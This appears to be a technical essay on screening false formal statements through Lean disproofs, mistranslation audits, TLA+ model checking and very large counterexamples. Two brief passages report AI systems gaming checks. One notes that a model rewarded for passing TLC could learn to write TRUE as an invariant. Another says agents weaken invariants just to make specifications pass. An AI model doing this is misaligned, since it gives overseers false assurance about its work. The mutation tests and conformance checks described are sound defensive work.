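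for every x, if H₁(x) and H₂(x), then C(x).

Without H₁, the claim is that H₂(x) implies C(x). A counterexample is an x for which H₂(x) is true and C(x) is false. H₁(x) must also be false, since otherwise the original theorem would imply C(x).

For example, if an integer x is at least 0 and x² = 9, then x = 3. Without the first hypothesis, −3 is a counterexample.

The original theorems come from Lean's mathematical library, a large set of translated exercises, and intermediate steps in AI-written proofs of competition problems. The method produced 575,039 problems from 321,929 theorems, taking well under a second per theorem. Before the method removes any hypotheses to create these problems, Lean deletes those that the original proof didn't use. The remaining hypotheses may still be unnecessary, because another proof might not use them. Some of the problems therefore have no counterexample,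 and nobody knows how many.

Most problems are too hard for an untrained model, so rewarding only complete solutions would leave it with little to learn from. Li and colleagues use the discarded hypothesis to give partial credit:

reward = 0.8·M + 0.2·A.

M is 1 if Lean accepts a proof that a counterexample exists, and 0 otherwise. A is 1 if Lean accepts a proof that some x violates the discarded hypothesis, and 0 otherwise. In the example, −3 can earn the full reward. The proposal −5 can earn only 0.2, because it is negative but its square is 25, and the proposal 3 should earn nothing. After each round, the models train on their successful attempts, weighted by reward.

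The models solved about 49% of held-out problems of the same kind on the first attempt, compared with 43% when they were trained on M alone. With nine attempts, they solved 54% and 47%, respectively.

The reward can credit a bad proposal for a counterexample that the prover found by itself. Lean checks that some counterexample exists, not that the proof uses the proposed one, and the prover often didn't use it. This may be one reason training the proposer helped so little. The untrained pair solved 26.2% of the held-out problems at the first attempt. Training only the proposer raised this to 30.9%, while training only the prover raised it to 47.2%.

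An earlier draft of the paper also contained the kind of fault that Li and colleagues try to detect. The claim in their main worked example concludes that the 14th term of a sequence isn't 523, so a counterexample needs that term to equal 523. In the draft, they instead asked for a sequence whose 14th term differs from 523. They marked a model's answer as correct although its 14th term was 0, which doesn't refute the claim. They corrected the target after a reader pointed out the mistake, but they don't say whether they repeated the experiments, so their figures call for some caution.

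### How many false statements the model caught

Li and colleagues tested the trained models on three benchmarks. The first has 1,058 problems that a model translated into Lean from textbooks of counterexamples. The second has about 3,000 unprovable statements that a model produced when translating problems from the FormalMATH dataset. The third has about 3,000 problems drawn from the reasoning steps that an AI prover produced while working on the same dataset.

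| Problems solved | Textbook counterexamples | Autoformalised statements | Reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline, one attempt | 127 | 111 | 144 |
| Trained models, one attempt | 222 | 174 | 213 |
| Best baseline, nine attempts | 224 | 249 | 234 |
| Trained models, nine attempts | 302 | 313 | 295 |

With one attempt, the gains over the best baseline are 74% for the textbook problems, 56% for autoformalised statements and 47% for reasoning steps. With nine attempts, the gains shrink to between 25% and 34%.

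The absolute numbers matter more for a screen. The trained models disproved about 6% of the autoformalised statements on the first attempt and about 10% within nine attempts, so a pipeline that relied on them would let through roughly nine in ten of these statements. The results for reasoning steps are similar. Li and colleagues warn that the benchmarks contain inaccuracies, so the real detection rate could be somewhat higher, since failing to disprove a true statement isn't a miss.

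The baselines were five open provers and four general-purpose models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2025 or earlier. Newer general-purpose models can disprove much harder statements if they have tools and a large budget. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave models 492 unsolved conjectures about integer sequences, which another AI system had translated into Lean. A model could settle a conjecture by proving either it or its negation. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them, at an average cost of about $10 each.

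Running a prover on the negation of each statement is expensive for a screen. It makes more sense when someone is already paying for a proof attempt, since the prover can work on the negation in the same session. Adamczewski points out that this also makes false conjectures useful as test problems, because a model can solve them by disproving them.

### Trying the negation after a failed proof

Disproof can also find bugs in ordinary software. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs*, use language models to translate server code into Lean and state each requirement as a theorem. The prover, DeepSeek-R1, gets five attempts at each theorem, with up to eight rounds of repair per attempt. If all five fail, it tries to prove the negation. If that fails too, a person has to look at the requirement.

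One requirement is that a login returns an error when two accounts share a phone number. In one version of the code, Xu and colleagues removed the check for shared numbers. To prove the negation of the requirement, the prover only has to describe a table with two such accounts and show that the login doesn't return the error.

On four projects without planted bugs, the prover proved 172 of 293 theorems, or 59%. The researchers didn't try to prove the negations of the remaining theorems. In the largest project, verification cost an average of $2.19 per API (an operation that other programs can call).

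They did so in a second experiment with 11 planted bugs. According to the paper's text, counterexamples exposed eight of them, but its results table shows only five at the proof stage. The models detected the other three earlier, while writing theorems for code that didn't fit the requirements. Three bugs went undetected at every stage. One of them recorded withdrawals from a bank account as positive amounts, so taking out $10 added $10 to the balance. A single withdrawal is enough to refute the requirement, yet the prover could prove neither the theorem nor its negation. A language model may therefore fail to disprove a statement even when a tiny counterexample exists.

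Provers also use negation to clean up their training data. In 2024, DeepSeek-Prover used a fine-tuned translation model to turn competition problems into Lean theorems, then trained on the results. Such methods can fill the training set with false, and therefore unprovable, statements. According to Li and colleagues, later provers such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 try to disprove a newly collected theorem when they can't prove it.

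### Counting mistranslations

Formal Conjectures offers the most detailed count of what goes wrong in translation. Its maintainers have fixed 291 statements that didn't express the intended mathematics:

| Source of the error | Cases |
|---|---|
| The translation changed the meaning, for example with a wrong quantifier or a missing hypothesis | 140 |
| The translation overlooked how Lean represents something, such as subtraction on natural numbers | 103 |
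| The translation misjudged Lean's syntax, for example with a misplaced bracket | 9 |
| The original text left a condition unstated | 23 |
| The literature had repeated the problem incorrectly | 15 |
| The original text was mathematically wrong | 1 |

In the last three rows, which cover 39 cases, the fault was already in the informal text. Comparing the Lean statement with that text might not reveal the fault, because the statement can match the text faithfully.

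Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove statements throughout the collection. According to *Formal Conjectures*, inspecting the results mainly reveals mistranslations. The 291 cases also include errors that human reviewers and outside provers found, so the count doesn't show how many errors were found through disproofs.

If a statement is disproved but the intended question is still open, the statement should be repaired. One problem in the collection is whether, for two fairly large sets A and B of whole numbers between 1 and N, some sum a + b, with a from A and b from B, must be composite. The translated statement covered every N from 1 upwards. It is false at N = 1, where both sets are {1} and the only sum, 2, is prime. But the mathematician who posed the problem meant sufficiently large N, so this counterexample has no bearing on the intended question.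 The corrected statement explicitly requires N to be sufficiently large.

An unexpectedly easy proof can also be a sign that a problem was misstated. Erdős Problem 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, with a + b exceeding n by more than C log n and both a and b larger than some small fraction of n. As originally written, the problem has a trivial solution, a = b = n. Both products are then (n!)², and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n once n is large. The source had left out an upper limit on the excess, also a multiple of log n, which rules this solution out. Trying to disprove the statement would not have revealed the omission, because the statement was true as written.

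An audit of 100 statements from the collection helps estimate how many errors remain, which can't be inferred from the 291 repairs. The set includes solved research problems, textbook theorems and simple test statements. The audit found 14 statements that didn't match their source. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems at least as hard as the original, three were weaker than intended, and four were unprovable as written.

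A perfect disprover could have caught only the four unprovable statements. AlphaProof ran ten times on the whole set at each of two search budgets and never produced a disproof.

Older collections can be worse. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries (31.8%) of published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet. These entries serve as reference translations, so a correct new translation can fail when compared with a faulty one.

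### True statements that nobody meant

A failed disproof is weak evidence that a statement is true. A counterexample may exist but be too hard to find, or the prover may not be good enough. Adamczewski also mentions that a conjecture may be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither it nor its negation has a proof.

If a statement is true and its hypotheses are consistent, none of the four screens gives grounds to reject it, even if it isn't what its author meant. Xu and colleagues found such mismatches when they checked about 300 generated backend theorems by hand. An average of about 18 per run compiled but didn't match the requirement. In theorems about database tables, this was mostly because the model had added conditions on the input. For instance, a theorem stating that a deposit adds one record when the table is empty is true and easy to prove, but it covers only the first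 deposit.

Such errors may be especially common among the statements that AI systems settle, because Adamczewski expects mistranslated conjectures to be easier to resolve than correct ones. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of the statements in a collection are mistranslated, and that a model settles 90% of these but only 25% of the rest. About 16% of the settled statements would then be mistranslated. In the one published check on such conjectures, people reviewed 44 from the same set that an earlier system had settled, and found no mistranslations. However, conjectures about integer sequences are relatively easy to state in Lean because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations.

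Statements in other fields depend on long chains of definitions, and experts may disagree about whether a translation is right. In 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Its Lean version used a statement that Formal Conjectures had already published, with only technical changes, so OpenAI couldn't have tailored the statement to its proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) still records a dispute over whether the formal statement matches the informal one.

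## Model checking AI-written TLA+ specifications on small instances

The contracts and theorems discussed so far mostly concern a single calculation, but faults in a distributed database often depend on the order in which messages arrive and machines fail. Engineers often describe such systems in TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language for concurrent and distributed systems. A TLA+ specification consists of a system model, which defines the steps the system can take, and the properties the system should have. A model checker called TLC explores every state that a small version of the system can reach. Language models can write both parts of the specification, and running TLC screens what they write.

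### How TLC finds a failing run

A system model declares variables, gives their initial values and lists the actions that can change them, with a condition for when each action can happen. An invariant is a property that must hold in every reachable state. The model checker TLC begins with the initial states and applies every possible action to each one. It tests the invariant on each new state and continues until there are no new states or the invariant fails.

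Take a lock that two threads share. A thread is idle, ready (it has seen that the lock is free) or locked (it holds the lock). An idle thread can become ready if the lock is free, a ready thread can take the lock, and a locked thread can release it and become idle again. The invariant is that at most one thread holds the lock:

```
MutualExclusion ==
  Cardinality({t \in Threads : state[t] = "locked"}) <= 1
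```

`Cardinality` counts the members of a set. TLC finds the following states, starting with the nearest:

| Steps from the start | New states (thread 1, thread 2) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (idle, idle) |
| 1 | (ready, idle), (idle, ready) |
| 2 | (locked, idle), (ready, ready), (idle, locked) |
| 3 | (locked, ready), (ready, locked) |
| 4 | (locked, locked) |

TLC prints a run in which both threads check the lock and then both take it, ending in a state that violates the invariant. Since TLC normally explores states in order of their distance from the initial state, no shorter run fails. The fault disappears if a thread checks and takes the lock in a single step.

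An invariant is a safety property. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes safety as what the system is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do, such as respond to every request. Only a whole run can refute a liveness property, by never reaching the required event. For example, two threads might keep passing a lock between them while a third waits forever. Checking liveness usually requires adding fairness assumptions to the system model, which rule out runs that neglect a possible action forever.

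### Limits on nodes, data and run length

TLC can finish only if the system has finitely many states, so the user has to choose a finite version. For systems with infinitely many states, *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) points to a separate tool, the TLA+ Proof System, which checks proofs. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), AI agents write such proofs and can first use TLC to test the invariants they plan to rely on. For some protocols, a theorem shows that checking instances up to a certain size is enough to cover all sizes.

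The user can limit the number of nodes, the data values and the length of a run. The nodes are usually listed in a configuration file, for example as threads t1, t2 and t3. Data values often need a limit. In Raft, a protocol that lets a group of servers agree on one log of commands, every election gets a higher number than the last, so even three servers have infinitely many states unless the user sets a highest election number. To limit the length of a run, the user can have TLC stop after a given number of steps. Torlak lists similar limits for checking program code: the number of objects, the number of bits in an integer and the length of the execution.

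Each limit hides different faults. A server that stores the election number in eight bits fails when the number reaches 256, even in a group of two servers. Capping the election number at 5 or the run at 100 steps would hide this fault.

A limit on run length isn't always necessary. Threads can take and release a lock forever, but they pass through only finitely many states. Once TLC has visited all of them, it has covered runs of every length.

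Each added process increases the computation needed for model checking because it multiplies the number of possible states. If each of n processes has three local states, there are 3ⁿ combinations, or 27 for three processes and 59,049 for ten.

Not all of these may be reachable. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests language models on eleven real systems, includes a model of a lock written by Claude Sonnet 4. Each thread is idle, spinning (waiting for the lock) or locked, and these thread states determine the other variables. With three threads, seven of the 27 combinations have more than one thread holding the lock, which the model never allows. The three threads can't all be spinning either, because a thread starts to spin only while another holds the lock, and a thread that releases the lock becomes idle. That leaves 19 reachable states. With ten threads,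 6,143 of the 59,049 combinations are reachable, or about a tenth.

Messages make the growth much worse. Suppose that each node can have at most one message in transit to each other node. There are n(n − 1) possible messages, and each is either in transit or not, so the number of combinations is

3ⁿ · 2^(n(n − 1)).

With three nodes, there are 27 × 64 = 1,728 possible states. With ten, there are about 7 × 10³¹, far too many to explore even if only a tiny share is reachable. Real protocols send several kinds of message with different contents, so they have even more states.

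The author of a system model therefore has to leave out details that don't affect the properties. *Specula* (Cheng, Su et al., 2026) presents a system whose AI agents make these choices. For a hash map shared by many threads, the agents modeled individual slots because one invariant required that no entry be lost. They left out the hash function because no invariant depended on it. The agents can also write several smaller models of one system, each for a different scenario.

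### From correct syntax to faithful models

The systems in SysMoBench range from a lock to ZooKeeper's procedure for electing a leader among its servers, and from 175 to 5,360 lines of source code. A language model gets the code and a list of actions that its TLA+ model must include. SysMoBench scores the result in four stages:

1. Syntax: a parser checks the TLA+ code.
2. Runtime: TLC explores some of the states. The score is the share of actions that occur without an error.
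3. Conformance: TLC checks whether the system model allows runs recorded from the real system. The score is the share of recorded actions that match.
4. Invariants: TLC checks safety and liveness properties supplied by the benchmark. Another language model first rewrites them to use the right variable names.

In the original tests, four language models from mid-2025 all scored 100% for syntax and runtime on the lock, and at least 80% for conformance and invariants. Etcd Raft, a widely used implementation of Raft, was much harder. When Cheng and colleagues simply gave the language models its code, only Claude Sonnet 4 wrote valid TLA+. Its best of five attempts scored 25% for runtime, 7.7% for conformance and 69.2% for invariants.

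The invariant score looks good only if one ignores the other two. If three quarters of the actions never occur without an error, the modeled system does little that could violate a safety property. It can still violate liveness properties, such as a requirement that it eventually answer a request. This may help explain why, across the benchmark, the models violated only 8.3% of safety properties but 41.9% of liveness properties. Cheng and colleagues themselves attribute the gap to weak reasoning about time, and they often found missing or incorrect fairness assumptions.

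The most common early failures were more basic. Language models used mathematical symbols such as ∀ where TLA+ requires ASCII equivalents, or mixed in Python syntax. At the runtime stage, they often omitted values for constants from TLC's configuration or compared values of incompatible types.

Newer language models have mostly overcome the syntax errors. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, an article by the benchmark's developers, gives 2026 results for 11 of them:

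| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Syntax | Near 100% for most |
| Runtime | 30% to 92% |
| Conformance | About 46% on average |
| Invariants | About 41% on average, from 16% to 81% (Gemini 3.1) |

The main problem now is that language models write a textbook version of the protocol instead of describing the code. In ZooKeeper, for example, a server keeps only the latest vote from each peer. Claude Sonnet's specification put every vote into a set and never removed the old ones. If a peer votes for A and then for B, the modeled server holds two votes from that peer instead of one. TLC can then explore states that never occur in the real system, so it may report faults that don't exist.

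The same model also had the opposite defect of ruling out behavior that the real system allows. When a ZooKeeper server in round 1 of an election receives a message from round 2, it moves to round 2 and then processes the message. In Claude's version, the server could not process such a message. The modeled system therefore never reached states that occur in ordinary elections, and TLC could not find any faults in them.

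A conformance check can catch both errors, but only if the recorded runs include the relevant action. The SIGOPS article describes a test in which one action of a lock never occurred in the recorded runs, so the TLA+ description of that action was not checked. The article reports that Specula achieves full conformance and invariant scores on SysMoBench. That result comes from people who developed both Specula and SysMoBench, but it suggests that agents that can run tools and repair their work do much better than a language model alone.

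### Properties that hardly anything violates

SysMoBench supplies the properties, so its scores don't show whether language models can write good ones. Hillel Wayne, a TLA+ consultant, argues that they usually can't. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026), he estimates that 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub contain the word "Claude" and says that nearly all the AI-written ones he sees check only obvious properties.

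One of his examples, from a security project, has an action for the arrival of a malicious payload. Stripped of other details, the action and its invariant are:

```
GadgetPayload ==
  /\ gadgetDetected' = TRUE
  /\ decision' = "block"

NoExploitAllowed ==
  gadgetDetected => decision = "block"
```

A prime marks a variable's value after the step, and `=>` means "implies". The action sets both variables at once, so the invariant always holds immediately afterwards. Checking the invariant could catch a forgotten update, but TLC can't find a violation in the action itself. An Alloy specification from the same project has an even weaker check. It defines an import as allowed if the policy permits unsigned data or the data is signed, and then asserts that signed data is allowed, which follows directly from the definition. The specification also didn't compile, so presumably nobody had run it.

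Wayne contrasts obvious properties with subtle ones, which fail because of an unlucky order of events or a mistake several steps earlier. Finding such failures is the main reason to use a model checker. If all the properties are obvious, a run without errors shows little more than that the author updated the variables consistently.

Human experts can also leave a property unchecked. Newcombe and colleagues report that Amazon's engineers used TLC to check a data structure in a lock manager but missed a liveness bug because they hadn't checked liveness.

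Wayne does cite an AI-written specification with a much subtler property, which requires that a read never returns data older than the latest committed version. But the person who prompted it was an expert, and the system already had a complete specification in another language. When Wayne and a client tried to get Claude to write a good liveness property, it failed even with explicit instructions. He adds that his article may soon be obsolete.

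### Checking whether a property notices faults

One response to Wayne's criticism is to test the properties themselves. Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Prover*, do this when they train a 20-billion-parameter language model to write TLA+. If TLC accepts a specification, they make a small change to its invariant and run TLC again. The changed invariant must fail. For a counter that runs from 0 to N, the invariant

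count ∈ 0..N

becomes false when the range changes to 1..N, because the counter starts at 0. An invariant that consists only of `TRUE` gives the mutation nothing to work on, so TLC still accepts the specification and the test rejects it.

Without a mutation test, a language model rewarded for passing TLC could learn to write `TRUE` as the invariant every time. On 30 held-out problems, TLC accepted nine of the trained model's specifications, and all nine passed the mutation test. TLC accepted seven specifications from a model trained with an alternative method, and one of those had an invariant equivalent to `TRUE`. Most of these runs used very small systems, typically with three processes, and each run had a 60-second limit.

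NoExploitAllowed passes the mutation test, even though it is one of Wayne's examples of a weak property. Changing "=" to "≠" makes the invariant require that the system not block a detected payload, and TLC finds a violation at once. This shows only that the original invariant isn't trivially true, so the test would not have satisfied Wayne.

Seeding a fault in the system model is more informative. In the lock example, we can split the single step that checks and takes the lock into two. This violates MutualExclusion, but not an invariant that only requires each thread to be idle, ready or locked. In Wayne's example, if the system fails to detect the payload and neither variable changes, NoExploitAllowed still holds because it applies only to payloads the system has detected. Seeding a set of faults like this one would show how little the property covers, although the result depends on which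 faults someone thinks to seed.

Using real faults avoids some of that arbitrariness. Cheng and colleagues had AI agents model older versions of the SysMoBench systems without giving them hints about known bugs. Model checking exposed known bugs in five of the systems. In one system, a failed attempt to take a lock released it for everyone.

*Specula* offers stronger evidence because its agents also write the invariants. Cheng and colleagues ran it on 48 open-source systems, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, and report finding 249 bugs. An invariant that can't fail would have found none of them. Specula reproduces every violation in the real code before counting it as a bug, which guards against errors in the system model. The team has reported 89 of the bugs to the systems' developers, who have so far confirmed 68 and fixed 24.

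The agents must give evidence for each invariant, such as a comment in the code or an old bug report. This evidence can lead them to write an invariant that differs from the textbook one. Raft normally requires servers to save an entry to disk before treating it as committed, but MongoDB can be configured to commit entries that are only in memory. The agents found this choice in the project's history and wrote a weaker invariant to match. Checking the textbook invariant would have produced false alarms.

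But agents also weaken invariants just to get a specification to pass. Specula therefore requires that the system model allow every recorded run and that TLC find no state that violates an invariant. Allowing more behavior makes the first check easier to pass but the second harder. The 249 bugs show that AI-written properties can be useful under these conditions, but not how many bugs those properties missed. A beginner who asks a chatbot for a specification has none of these safeguards.

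### Evidence for small scopes

Even a good property catches a fault only if the fault appears in the small instance that TLC explores. According to the small scope hypothesis, most faults do. Early tests of this hypothesis used data structures such as search trees, for which a tool can generate every small input. In *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing*, Coppit, Yang and colleagues (2005) tried this method on a larger program, Galileo, which NASA uses to estimate the reliability of complex systems.

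Galileo takes as input a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole. Coppit and colleagues set separate limits on the number of events and on two kinds of constraint between them. They aimed for six events and one constraint of each kind, because they knew of tricky cases within those limits. They compared Galileo's answers with those of a simpler, slower program. When the answers differed, experts worked out the right one by hand, which was feasible because the trees were small.

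At first, the generator couldn't produce trees with more than three events, so Coppit and colleagues simplified its task and added the missing details afterwards. They eventually tested more than 250,000 trees and found significant faults in Galileo, in the formal specification and in the program they used for comparison. They call this a limited positive result from a single experiment. It shows that small inputs can reveal faults in a complex program, but it doesn't measure what share of the faults they reveal.

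For distributed systems, the best evidence comes from Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*. They randomly sampled 198 serious user-reported failures in five widely used systems, including Cassandra and Redis. For each failure, they worked out the fewest nodes and input events (such as a client write, a crash or a service start) that would trigger it.

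| At most | Nodes | Input events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% of failures | 23% of failures |
| 2 | 84% | 73% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% |

This avoids a weakness in the Alloy case studies, where analysts could count only the bugs that a small search had found. Most of the failures in this sample had occurred on large clusters and escaped the developers' own tests. The sample is still biased because it includes only failures that developers had confirmed and resolved. Failures that need many nodes are probably harder to diagnose, so they may be underrepresented.

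One failure needed more than 1,024 nodes. It happened when connections to Redis exceeded the operating system's limit and the code mishandled the error. A three-node model with the real limit would miss this failure, but a model with the limit set to 2 could expose it.

A failure that needs only a few nodes can still take many steps. In one failure of the file system HDFS, a user uploads a block of data and then adds to it, and a second storage machine starts. The main server queues the block for copying under version number 100, but the addition raises the number to 101 on the first storage machine. That machine then rejects the copy request because the numbers don't match, so the data remains in only one place. Each of these three input events involves several messages, and a TLA+ model might need a step for each message. Yuan and colleagues found that the order of events mattered in 88%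 of the failures that needed more than one event.

Amazon's experience with its database DynamoDB shows how many steps it can take to expose a bug. Its engineers had tested the code extensively with simulated faults and had written detailed informal proofs of the design. One of them then wrote a TLA+ specification in a couple of weeks and checked it with TLC on ten machines. TLC found a bug that could lose data when a particular sequence of failures and recoveries coincided with other work. According to Newcombe and colleagues, the shortest run that exposed it had 35 steps. They add that Amazon has often seen combinations of events at least that complicated in practice.

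The 35-step fault shows the danger of a tight limit on run length, since a search with Alloy's default of ten steps would have missed it. The fault is consistent with the finding about three nodes, because TLC found it in a finite version of the system.

Covering long runs also takes less computation than their number suggests, because TLC explores each distinct state only once. With two possible actions at each step, there are 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, runs of 35 steps, but different runs can reach the same states. In the lock example, either thread can check the lock first, and both orders lead to the state (ready, ready). When the number of states gets too large, it therefore usually makes sense to reduce the number of nodes and data values first and let TLC follow the remaining states to the end.

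## Errors whose first counterexample is very large

Three nodes were enough to trigger 98% of the failures that Yuan and colleagues sampled, but a search that stops at three nodes can't find the other 2%. Some errors appear only when a quantity crosses a fixed threshold, or when a trend that held for millions of cases reverses. Others depend on a machine limit that the model leaves out, or on unusual conditions that rarely coincide. Running more small tests doesn't help with any of these, but the reason and the remedy differ for each.

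### Trends that reverse very late

Number theory has false claims that hold for far more cases than a tester would normally try. One of them concerns prime factors. Let Ω(n) be the number of prime factors of n, counting repeats, so that Ω(12) = 3 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The Liouville function λ(n) is 1 if Ω(n) is even and −1 if it is odd. Its running total is

L(n) = λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(n).

Pólya's conjecture, from 1919, is that L(n) ≤ 0 for every n ≥ 2. This would mean that, for every such n, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. The values of L(n) for n = 2 to n = 10 are 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2, −1 and 0.

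Brent and van de Lune (2011), in *A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function*, trace the search for a counterexample to Pólya's conjecture. Pólya checked the conjecture up to 1,500, and Lehmer extended this to 600,000 in 1956. Haselgrove disproved it in 1958 without giving an explicit counterexample, though his calculations suggested one near 1.8 × 10^361. Lehman found a much smaller one in 1960, and in 1980 Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257, where L(n) = 1.

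The early values mislead because L(n) is negative on average and its trend changes slowly. The Riemann hypothesis is an unproved claim about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie. If it is true, L(x)/√x behaves like a constant of about −0.68 plus a sum of waves in log x, one for each zero. Pólya's conjecture fails only where enough waves peak together to outweigh the constant. They barely do so around n = 906 million, where L(n) reaches a maximum of 829, which is less than 0.03 when divided by √n.

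Each wave in log x repeats whenever x grows by a fixed factor, about 1.56 for the slowest wave. Lehmer's 600,000 cases therefore covered only about 30 cycles of that wave, and the first counterexample comes in the 47th. Checking two neighboring values of n is almost the same as checking one, since L(n) changes by only 1 from each number to the next.

Random tests below 600,000 can't find a counterexample, because there are none in that range. Widening the range to a billion helps only a little. The counterexamples in it lie in a stretch of about 338,000 numbers, so a random n hits one with a probability of at most 0.034%, and 100 tests miss them all about 97% of the time. Checking every n in order works much better, because each total is the previous one plus λ(n). Around 1994, Lioen and van de Lune scanned the numbers up to 250 billion and found no counterexamples beyond Tanaka's.

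Larger counterexamples exist. *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (Humphries, 2011) shows, assuming several unproved hypotheses, that they make up a positive share of all numbers if each n has weight 1/n. Numerical estimates put the share at about 0.012%.

A case-by-case search cannot practically settle the Mertens conjecture, which dates from 1897. It uses the Möbius function μ(n), which equals λ(n) if n has no repeated prime factor and 0 otherwise. The conjecture is that M(x), the sum of μ(n) for all positive integers n ≤ x, satisfies |M(x)| < √x for every x > 1. For example, M(10) = −1, and √10 is about 3.16.

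Odlyzko and te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985 without finding a specific x that violates it. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, explain the argument, which starts by assuming that the conjecture is true. In that case, with y = log x,

M(x)/√x ≈ 2·[α₁ cos(γ₁y − ψ₁) + α₂ cos(γ₂y − ψ₂) + …],

where each term is again a wave from one zero of the zeta function. Even the largest wave contributes at most about 0.18. But the sum of all the α's is infinite, so the total goes beyond 1 or −1 if enough waves line up.

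Such alignments are so rare that drawing random values of x will almost certainly miss them. As a rough illustration, if each wave were near its peak a fifth of the time, independently of the others, fifty waves would be near their peaks together about once in 10^35 tries.

Odlyzko and te Riele instead turned the search for y into the geometric problem of finding a point close to a given target in a high-dimensional grid, for which good algorithms exist. With newer algorithms, Kim and Nguyen needed about half a day on a single processor core to find a suitable y of about 1.96 × 10^19. A weighted sum of the waves at that y is about −1.007, and by a theorem, there must then be a counterexample below roughly e^(1.96 × 10^19), a number with about 8.5 × 10^18 digits. The smallest counterexample could be much lower, but nobody has found one explicitly.

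One proposed formula shows how little the small cases reveal. It puts the peaks of |M(x)|/√x at about

½ · √(log log log x),

which is 0.57 at x = 10^16 and 0.60 at x = 10^32. It doesn't reach 1 until x is about e^(5.15 × 10^23). Kim and Nguyen's much lower limit casts doubt on this formula, but the surviving alternatives also depend on log log log x.

Both conjectures are false for the unbounded integers themselves, so neither has a valid proof, but a small counterexample search would let both through.

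### Fixed thresholds

A claim about software often first fails at a number that a programmer chose. Suppose a buffer holds 10,000 entries, and the code that handles insertion into a full buffer has a fault. A test needs at least 10,001 insertions to trigger the fault, so a million tests of 1,000 operations each will all pass.

Longer tests may not help much if they insert and remove entries at random. If both operations are equally likely and removing from an empty buffer does nothing, filling a buffer of capacity N takes N(N + 1) operations on average, which is 12 for a capacity of 3 and about 100 million for a capacity of 10,000.

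Fixed thresholds also explain the earlier cases of the program that returned a count modulo 1,000,003 and the Redis failure caused by a connection limit.

Large clusters can also fail because nodes can't process messages fast enough. Suppose every node receives a status report from every other node each second, and each report lists all n nodes. Each node then processes about n² entries per second. At 10 microseconds per entry, this takes a tenth of each node's time in a 100-node cluster. Beyond 316 nodes, a second's reports take more than a second to process, so the backlog grows and nodes may start to treat healthy peers as dead. Testing the 100-node cluster more often wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a TLA+ model unless it included the processing time.

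Proofs over unbounded integers can expose the buffer fault if the model includes the buffer's capacity, because the proof must then cover insertion into a full buffer. If the model represents the buffer as an unbounded list, the proof may succeed even though the real program has the fault.

### Machine limits missing from the model

Even the obvious implementation of Abs, which returns −x when x is negative, can fail on real hardware. Dafny's `int` type includes every integer, but many programs use 32-bit signed integers, which run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest of these has no positive counterpart, so negating it in Java gives the same number, and the method returns a negative result. A tester that draws inputs uniformly at random has a one in 4.3 billion chance of hitting this input on each test, and would need about 13 billion tests to find it with 95% probability.

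A better-known fault of this kind went unnoticed in binary search for two decades. The program keeps track of the part of a sorted array that may still contain the target, from position `low` to position `high`, and looks at the middle:

```
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

Bloch (2006) explains in *Extra, Extra* that the sum of `low` and `high` in a binary search can exceed 2^31 − 1 even when the midpoint would fit. If an array has 1.5 billion elements and the target is in the upper half, `low` is 750,000,000 and `high` is 1,499,999,999 after the first step. Their sum, 2,249,999,999, is too large for a 32-bit signed integer, so it wraps around to −2,044,967,297. Half of that is still negative, and Java stops with an error because an array has no negative positions.

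Bloch gives the threshold as 2^30 elements, or about a billion. The smallest array that can fail has one more element, because the sum overflows only if the last position is at least 2^30. All tests on smaller arrays pass. A test at the threshold needs about 4.3 GB of memory if the elements are 32-bit integers.

Jon Bentley had proved and tested this binary search in his book *Programming Pearls*. Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had the same fault for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Bloch's first repair for C and C++ wasn't guaranteed to work either, because the C standard leaves signed integer overflow undefined. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

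The binary search program could be proved correct over unbounded integers, where the midpoint always lies between `low` and `high`. *A survey of binary search* reports much debate about whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the integer type. Either way, the proof doesn't apply to a program that uses bounded integers.

AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, with a machine-checked proof that compressing and then decompressing any input under 1 GiB returns the original data. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports about 660 sessions with Claude Code over two months. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan describes having a Claude agent attack the library. He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case evidence that the code was verified made the agent give up.

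The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to the code under test. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. It calculates this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around at 2^64. If n is 2^64 − 1, the result is 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and may then read far more data into them. A 156-byte file can trigger the fault if its header contains the largest possible size. Only 24 of the 2^64 possible values of n make the sum wrap around. If the 105 million runs had each used a random size, the chance of hitting one of these values would have been about one in seven billion.

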